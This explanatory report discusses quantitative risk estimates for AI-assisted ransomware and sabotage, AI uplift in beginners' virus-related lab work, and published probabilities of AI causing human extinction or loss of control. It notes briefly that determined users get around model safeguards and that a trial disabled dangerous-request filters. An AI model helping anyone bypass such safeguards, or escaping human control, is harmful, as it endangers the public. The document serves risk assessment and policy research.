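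Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, since people who disagree with everyone else should usually be less certain. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline and apparently hadn't looked at that baseline. The check measures consistency, not calibration, because all nine experts could agree and still be wrong.

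For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

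The simulated panel also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the prompt stated that this AI could also solve all the easier exercises. The human experts as a group did not make this logical error. The panel's answers varied less than the humans' did, which could be mistaken for precision. But one language model simulated all five experts, so they share the same training and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

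### Combining the estimates

Experts find it easiest to name the most likely value of an uncertain quantity, but multiplying most likely values gives the wrong total when the ranges are lopsided. For quantities, the team therefore fitted a curve called a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a peak *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the number of ransomware groups peaks at 10 and can't go below 1 or above 40, the mean is 13.5. If attempts per group peak at 200 between limits of 75 and 500, the mean is 229. Multiplying the means gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the peaks. (The team's own bounds are percentiles, not hard limits, so its means will differ somewhat.)

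If every step in the table had the success rate at the bottom of its range, about 1 attempt in 6,000 would end in a payment, compared with 1 in 5 if every step were at the top. Both extremes are very unlikely, because all ten separate estimates would have to be far off in the same direction. In a Monte Carlo simulation of these ten steps, most results would fall very roughly between 1 in 500 and 1 in 25.

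In each run of their simulation, Murray and colleagues drew all the values from a single expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and another expects no change in either. Drawing both values from the same expert gives a fourfold loss half the time and no change the other half, so the average loss is 2.5 times the original. Drawing each value separately would give an average of 2.25 times and would often produce a twofold loss, which neither expert expects.

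With the human estimates for ransomware, a minority of very large values pulled the average increase in loss above the middle half of the results. Most of the simulated outcomes were therefore smaller than the "expected loss", so a decision-maker would need to see the whole distribution.

That distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, which doesn't show the risk of rare disasters such as a blackout that costs billions. The team accepts that its method handles such disasters poorly, because experts struggle to factor them into an average by intuition. It suggests modelling them separately and reporting the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

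### What the estimates suggest

The largest estimated increase with the AI of late 2025 was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that language models already write personalised emails and gather information about their targets. This is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasive writing. The benchmarks are therefore least relevant to this scenario, and no panel of human experts gave estimates for it.

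The two decreases are probably in part artefacts. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean by itself. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 0 to 100, giving a PERT mean of 23. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the mean drops to 12. The calculated risk then falls by about half, even though the estimator believes AI helps the attacker.

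The main factor behind the increases varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. For ransomware, AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller companies but hardly increased the number attacking large ones. For sabotage of power companies, it increased the number of groups attacking large companies but hardly increased the number attacking smaller ones. An AI able to solve every exercise in both benchmarks would raise the estimated losses well above the level for late 2025.

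Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, but they think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack deserves more attention. The reactor study's ranking was also more reliable than its total, but Rasmussen's team had measured failure rates for many components. In the cyberattack study, one language model produced eight of the nine sets of estimates, and the errors in its ranges were serious enough to turn an increase into a decrease. Defenders could use the rankings as suggestions about what to investigate, though the human estimates for ransomware deserve more trust than the rest.

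### When one success makes another more likely

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps may look like the mistake of treating a reactor's backup systems as independent. If two steps are independent and each succeeds half the time, both succeed 25 percent of the time. But if the same careless companies fail to stop both steps, both could succeed up to 50 percent of the time.

To avoid this, the team asks experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one has. If half of attacks get past the first step and all of those get past the second, the right answers are 0.5 and 1, and the product is 0.5. Multiplying the answers is then correct however closely the steps are linked, provided that experts answer the question as asked. An expert who pictures a typical company, instead of one that has already let a hacker in, will give too low a figure. The team also counts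 each step only as a success or failure, although a clumsy break-in that sets off an alarm makes every later step harder.

The questions do less to account for links between the other factors. If AI makes each attack more profitable, more criminals will carry out attacks, so the number of attackers depends on the success rate and the damage. The uncertainties are linked too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI proves useful to criminals. If it does, both the number of attackers and the success rate double; if not, neither changes. The product of the two then has a 50 percent chance of quadrupling. An analyst who treats the doublings as independent will put that chance at 25 percent and underestimate the risk of a very bad outcome.

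A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each element's probability depends on the elements leading into it. For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is useful to attackers, and that two steps in an attack each succeed 80 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent if it isn't. Each step then succeeds half the time overall, but both succeed in 34 percent of attacks. New evidence can also update the network's probabilities. If the first step succeeds, the probability that AI is useful rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the second step's chance of success rises from 50 to 68 percent.

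Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenario-based approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks. In their view, the two main advantages of networks are that they show how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones and that analysts can update them with new test results or incidents. They point out that large networks are hard to compute and need many more probabilities, which experts struggle to estimate well.

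The two approaches overlap, because Murray and colleagues also build their risk models as Bayesian networks. They deliberately keep these networks simple, with each step depending only on the step before it and on the AI's benchmark score. They note that an analyst can't use such a network to calculate how success in one step affects the odds of success in any other. A fuller network would describe the attack more accurately, but it would need more estimates, and nine volunteers already had to give 50 sets of estimates for one scenario. Including a link with a badly guessed strength may also do more harm than leaving it out.

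### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The benchmark scores connect the estimates only weakly to actual AI systems. Experts need to know which exercises an AI can solve, and the team simplified this to the hardest one. In the BountyBench results they used, the best system had solved five of 47 exercises, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of exercises, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. Ranks 1 to 14 total 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest exercises, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

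The ranking rests on judgments by language models, which a human expert checked for some of the exercises. The best system was allowed three tries per exercise, so its results overstate its ability. The public results also left out newer systems, so they understate what AI could do at the time, and nobody can tell which error is larger.

With this design, the estimates stay usable when a new AI system comes out, because anyone can look up the system's scores and read off the corresponding loss without asking the experts again. But once AI systems solve every exercise, the scores can no longer separate a strong system from a much stronger one, and the team would have to choose harder tests and repeat the elicitation.

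The calculations also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out because determined users can still get around them, and suggest adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. In the invented example, AI raised the loss from $100 million to $297 million. If safeguards kept four in five groups from using the AI, the increase would be only about $39 million. The estimates omit the effect of a developer's own safeguards, which is what the developer most needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

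The models also leave out defenders' reactions, because the team thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster. But companies also use AI to find and repair flaws, and they spend more on security after heavy losses. If defenders in the example brought the success rate back down to 10 percent, the loss would be $198 million instead of $297 million. Criminals may also run out of easy targets, so each extra attempt would bring in less. Other effects could increase losses, such as new kinds of attack that fit none of the nine scenarios. The calculation holds everything fixed except what AI does for attackers, and it isn't clear whether this makes the total too high or too low.

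### Asking for the total instead

A researcher could avoid most of this by describing a new AI system to specialists and asking how much damage they expect it to do in a year. The specialists could use everything they know about the system, not just two benchmark scores. They could also allow for better defences, police operations, government intervention and criminals who change their plans. A formula omits these unless someone has added a term for them.

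This approach would also stop the organisers from hiding a disagreement. Experts who give similar answers about every step but would give very different totals must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the formula omits. A total calculated only from their answers about the steps then looks like a consensus, even though the organisers have imposed their own view of how attacks work.

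Supporters of the step-by-step method can reply that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different things. If one is thinking of phishing and another of power cuts, the organisers can't tell whether the two disagree about the facts. Narrow questions are easier to think about, make experts consider the same event, and show where the expected damage comes from, which a single total can't do. An expert asked directly for the total must still combine attackers, attempts and success rates somehow, and will probably do it less carefully than a computer.

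Direct estimates are easier to justify when the formula leaves out important effects, as it does when a new technology changes how attackers and defenders behave. Step-by-step estimates make more sense for deciding which safeguard to pay for. Researchers could settle part of the argument by asking similar groups of experts for both kinds of estimate for the coming year and comparing the answers with what happens, but Murray and colleagues report no such comparison.

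A rough total helps check the steps. The team cites about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year, which is about 14 for each of the 700 affiliates it assumes. Its figures of 200 attempts and a 6.4 percent success rate imply about 13 technically successful attacks per group. The choice of 200 therefore looks sensible, even though one of the calculations behind it is flawed. But the agreement is only weak evidence, because the figure of 700 is a guess and a ten-person group should manage more attacks than a lone affiliate.

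### Checking against recorded losses

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses then hardly change, analysts know they need to review the model. But the team admits there is little data on losses traceable to AI.

The nine cyber models would be hard to refute even with better data. Their forecasts are for a world where every attacker in a scenario uses the best AI without restrictions and defenders don't adapt. If losses turn out lower than forecast, the estimates might be wrong, criminals might have been slow to adopt AI, or safeguards might have worked. To test the forecasts, researchers would need to know how many attackers used AI and include that in the calculation.

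Losses also swing widely for reasons unrelated to AI. Ransomware payments passed $1 billion in 2023 and fell by about 36 percent in 2024, the year police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit, according to figures Murray and colleagues cite from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. If AI had raised 2024 payments by 50 percent above that level, the total would still have been 4 percent lower than in 2023, and someone looking only at the total would have concluded that AI made no difference.

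Single steps are easier to test. Researchers could give some hackers access to an AI system and others none, have both groups attack the same practice network, and compare how many gain administrator rights. A few dozen attempts per group would be enough to detect a large difference. The team would prefer evidence from such trials to expert guesses, but notes that the trials are expensive, cannot realistically simulate espionage by a leading state, and only measure existing AI systems.

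## AI-assisted biological attacks: forecasts and laboratory trials

Ransomware gangs carry out roughly 10,000 attacks a year, so analysts have a total to check their estimates against. They have no such total for the attack that many biosecurity specialists worry about, in which one person or a small group uses AI to help make a virus and starts an epidemic, because no one is known to have done this, with or without AI.

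Jackson and colleagues describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few methods for estimating how likely its scenarios are. But researchers have put numbers on biological attacks by asking forecasters and by testing in a laboratory how much AI helps beginners.

### Forecasting an epidemic

The simplest method is to ask people to estimate the probability. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

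The median specialist gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the specialists put the risk at 1.25 percent. They lowered that to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

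| Scenario | Chance in a year | Expected deaths a year, at least | Chance of ten years without such an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 97% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 86% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 88% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 96% |

The expected deaths are the probability multiplied by 100,000. They are minimums, because the question covered any toll above that number. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 7,500 and from 1,500 to 37,500.

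As with any rare disaster, no single year will resemble the average, so a health service that prepared for 1,500 extra deaths would be wrongly prepared every year. Ten years without such a disaster are likely under all four probabilities, so we won't soon learn from experience which one is right.

Forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the same institute and again found a median of 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader event that included damage of a trillion dollars or more. But a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that 200-fold difference is between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Some of the disagreement may be about accidental laboratory leaks,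 which the definition also covered, rather than about AI or terrorism.

Even median forecasts can differ widely between groups. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 1 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 percent.

### A milestone that came early

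Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

This matters for the 0.3 percent, because the baseline depends on how likely a forecaster thinks the milestone is. If *q* is the chance that AI reaches it in time to matter, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't, a consistent forecaster's baseline must be

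$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1 - q) \times r$$

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can be at most 0.2, so someone who gives both median answers must think the milestone has at most a one in five chance of arriving. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what any one specialist believed. Once AI had reached the milestone, the forecast consistent with these answers was 1.5 percent.

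The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed didn't give that answer; its median was still 0.3 percent, even though it began work in August 2025 at the earliest, months after o3 had passed the test. The panel was a different mix of people, who may not have known about the result. But people also often decide, once a machine has passed a test, that the test meant less than it seemed to, and a conditional forecast commits forecasters to little if they can reinterpret the condition afterwards.

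The answers were more consistent when the condition concerned what people could do in a laboratory. The first panel gave 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and the second gave 1.3 percent if half of the beginners in a trial completed its main tasks.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Until recently, evidence about what people could do in a laboratory with AI was scarce. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. According to METR (2026), o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. That result did not show whether a beginner could use such advice to succeed in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual.

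Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group a sample came from.

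The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 percent), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict these figures in advance:

| Median forecast | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
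| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts even though they knew the work best, but there were only 17 of them, so some of the difference may be chance. Across the two surveys, forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but to help beginners much more than it did. Because these errors run in opposite directions, an analyst can't correct the forecasts by scaling them all up or down.

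After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, and estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

### What the trial can and can't exclude

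Four successes in one group and five in the other are too few to show much about AI's effect. Success was 0.79 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent.

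After the trial, the researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The number with AI could be below 20 because the AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

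The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish whether AI helps. The statistical model gives an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps at least a little. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. The data make a large effect, such as a fivefold increase, very unlikely for these people, tasks and AI models.

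The most obvious limit is the age of the models. For most of the trial, participants had models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, and developers have released much stronger models since. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project.

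AI seems to help beginners far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is just above the high end of the laboratory study's interval. The comparison is loose, because one study counted correct answers and the other counted finished laboratory tasks. Still, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also tentatively concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work. A developer who tests only computer-based tasks will probably overestimate what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

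The models in the on-screen study often scored higher alone than the beginners who were using them, so better interfaces or more practice might raise the laboratory figure even if the models did not improve. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect little change soon. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7 percent if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models that would test the 2026 forecast.

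### From uplift to the probability of an epidemic

Even a perfect trial would measure only one step. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much a given result would change the chance of an epidemic. He works on AI policy and also helped to run the laboratory trial. His model covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus, and leaves out states and other kinds of biological weapon. For each group *g* of people, it multiplies the number of people *A*, the share *L* who could make the virus, the share *S* whom nobody would stop, and the share *R* who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the sum by the chance *E* that an attack becomes an epidemic:

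$$P \approx E \times \sum_g A_g \times L_g \times S_g \times R_g$$

In his main scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps attackers produce plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory.

| Group | People | Able to make the virus, before and with AI | Attempts a year per million able people, before and with AI |
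|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

Without AI, 200,000 of the graduates could make the virus, and at 0.03 attempts per million of them a year, they would make one attempt in about 170 years. With AI, 2.2 million could make it and the attempt rate doubles, which gives one attempt every seven or eight years. Police or other defences would stop some of these attempts. Righetti assumes that one in five of the rest would start an epidemic, killing perhaps 2.5 million people.

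For all three groups together, AI raises the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent ranges for the chance of an epidemic overlap, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a team that hadn't seen it. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism once used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

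The result depends most on how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure. Righetti estimated this from case studies of past bioterrorists, comparisons with other rare events, and interviews. If his figures for willingness are all ten times too high, the estimate of extra deaths falls from 12,000 to 1,200, but AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. That multiplier depends on how willingness differs between groups. AI raises the number of people able to attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises less than that, mainly because Righetti thinks the people AI makes capable are much less likely to attack than biology PhDs are. If they are just as willing, he has greatly underestimated how much AI adds to the risk.

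Parry and colleagues' forecasters saw a weaker link between laboratory results and epidemics than Righetti does. If a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate of epidemic risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Righetti gets a sevenfold increase from a gain half as large, 10 percentage points. Part of the difference is that the forecasters' figure includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which helping beginners would hardly affect. If Righetti's initial 0.15 percent makes up half of their 0.3 percent, multiplying that half by seven brings the total to about 1.2 percent. This is less than twice their 0.7 percent, a small gap compared with the 200-fold spread within the panel.

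The laboratory trial also suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 very likely fell short of Righetti's scenario. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts AI's effect on completing the core tasks between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7, which excludes a gain of 10. The whole project Righetti has in mind is probably harder than the trial's tasks.

His figure of 14,000 deaths is the middle value of a very lopsided range, from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for such ranges, the average is about four times the middle value, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. The worst 5 percent of cases would then contribute about half of that average. Leaving them out as far-fetched would halve the estimate, but including them makes it depend mostly on guesses about events nobody has seen.

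### The same evidence as a yes or no

Developers avoid most of this by asking only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The AI company Reflection did so before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small number of beginners had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project. Some used Beam and others used a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders then checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans out, and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

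Reflection wrote that, because of the small sample and a significant outlier, it could "only conclude" that neither model gives beginners material help. But a small sample with an outlier is a reason for uncertainty, and can't establish that help is absent any more than nine successes in a laboratory can. Since every participant used one of the two AI models, the trial also can't show how much either helps beyond what the internet offers. It could at most show whether Beam adds to the risk Kimi K3 already poses, which is a sensible question for a developer but a different one. An interval would have shown readers how large an effect the trial could have missed.

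Conclusions from the larger trial can depend on the burden of proof. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and that wording doesn't settle which burden of proof applies. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and more than a doubling, so a developer that wants proof of help before adding safeguards would treat the threshold as not met, while one that wants proof of safety would treat it as met.

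Converting the trial's results into a probability separates how much risk AI adds from how much risk is acceptable, but people can still confuse the two when they use numbers. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" sets only the size of an event, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would meet it at any probability, including the probability before AI. Righetti suggests that his main scenario meets the definition because it adds about $100 billion a year in expected damage, but expected damage depends on probability as well as size.

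Koessler and colleagues favor basing decisions on capability because it is easier to measure than risk. That reason is weaker in biology. Specialists told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that hands-on skill and uncertain data make it hard to set a credible baseline even for capability tests. But risk estimates are even less certain, because they also require a guess about the number of terrorists.

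A yes-or-no answer is less useful for deciding how much to spend on safeguards. In the institute's 2025 study, two safeguards lowered the estimated annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. If an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with 100 billion dollars, or about 8 million per death, so the benefit is about 7 billion dollars a year. That is well above the cost of the safeguards if they cost a billion dollars (an invented figure). For a forecaster whose risk estimates are all sixty times lower, like those at the bottom quartile of the later panel, the benefit is only about 120 million dollars, which is less than the cost. But if that forecaster also expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people, the benefit rises to about 3 billion dollars and the safeguards are worth having.

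## Loss of control: probabilities with no record to check them against

Righetti could count biology graduates and study past bioterrorists, but there are no comparable data for loss of control. People have never permanently lost control of an AI system, and the systems that worry specialists most don't exist yet. Even so, the best-known numbers in the debate concern this risk. AI researchers call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction.

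Many people first heard of these probabilities in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

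### What the estimates refer to

People often cite Hubinger's figure alongside others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a 25 percent estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but for a different event. The 2022 forecasting tournament that produced estimates for engineered pathogens also covered AI. The last column of the table shows each probability spread evenly over its period.

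| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Equivalent risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median (2022) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, median (2022) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Hinton (2024) | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
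| Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Unknown |

Hubinger's estimate is similar to the bottom of Hinton's range but covers a third of the time. If the yearly risk were constant, his estimate would imply a risk of more than 27 percent over thirty years. Hubinger's probability is at least 26 times the superforecasters' in total and more than 200 times theirs per year. A constant risk is a simplification, since the danger presumably depends on when much more capable systems arrive.

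The estimates also cover different events. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13 percent, over five times their figure for extinction. The extinction estimates can also include misuse, such as a terrorist releasing a virus designed with AI. People could also lose control of AI without anyone dying, so none of the figures in the table is strictly a probability of loss of control.

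The estimates also vary widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The wording of the question affects the answers too, at least among people with no training in forecasting. When asked for the chance of human extinction, members of the public gave a median of 5 percent under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another.

The organisers had hoped that discussion would narrow the gap between specialists and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither side had moved the other much. This would be puzzling if both sides had been weighing the same evidence impartially, but Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirmation of what they already believe when no result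 will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong.

### A reference class, a theory or a track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a record of good forecasts on similar questions. They think nobody can do any of these for extinction caused by AI. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

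Statisticians call a set of similar past events a reference class. A car insurer might use the accidents of drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for unusual political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as one of many failed negotiations, or as one of many withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or be able to control it. They accept, as Knight did, that the insurer's case and the AI case differ in degree.

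With a good theory, researchers can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have tried to forecast powerful AI in a similar way, by estimating how much computing the human brain does and when computers will match it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the asteroid physics, and they point out that such a forecast doesn't cover whether people would keep control.

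The tournament provides some evidence about forecasters' track records, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6 percent.

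The superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress is a weak reason to prefer the AI experts' 3 percent. The experts also thought an AI system was unlikely to win a gold medal in mathematics, and predicting that takes different knowledge from predicting whether AI will kill people. The error explains only part of the gap between the two groups, because when the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction rose only to about 1 percent.

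Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a perfect scoring system would miss the error they worry about most, which is overestimating the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

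Most of the difficulty comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If both forecasters answered the same 300 questions about independent one-in-a-million events, the second would expect about three to happen, and the exaggeration would soon be obvious. Such a test can show whether someone overestimates rare events in general, but not whether a forecaster who does well on floods and plane crashes knows anything about superintelligent AI.

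Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons to expect estimates that are too high. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to err upward. People are also more likely to study AI if they think it will change the world, and more likely to make forecasts about it if they fear it. Among 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. One would expect a figure like this from such a group whether the true risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but they set aside the reasons for this because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. That view about policy doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too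 low.

They still want more numerical forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks and its effects on jobs and military spending, where outcomes will become known and forecasters can build a relevant record. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts on AI.

### What ten quiet years would prove

Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If everyone is still alive afterwards, the first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90. The evidence favours the lower forecast by

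$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

to 1. An observer who began by trusting both equally would now favour the first by 52 to 48. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need 32 such decades, each with a fresh and independent forecast. It would take about 3,000 years to distinguish 1 percent from one in a million.

If the extinction happened, it would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but no one would be left to notice. People can therefore only observe survival, which slightly favours the lower forecast. Forecasts of rare reactor disasters are easier to check because hundreds of reactors run at the same time and accumulate thousands of reactor-years within a few decades, while there is only one humanity to observe.

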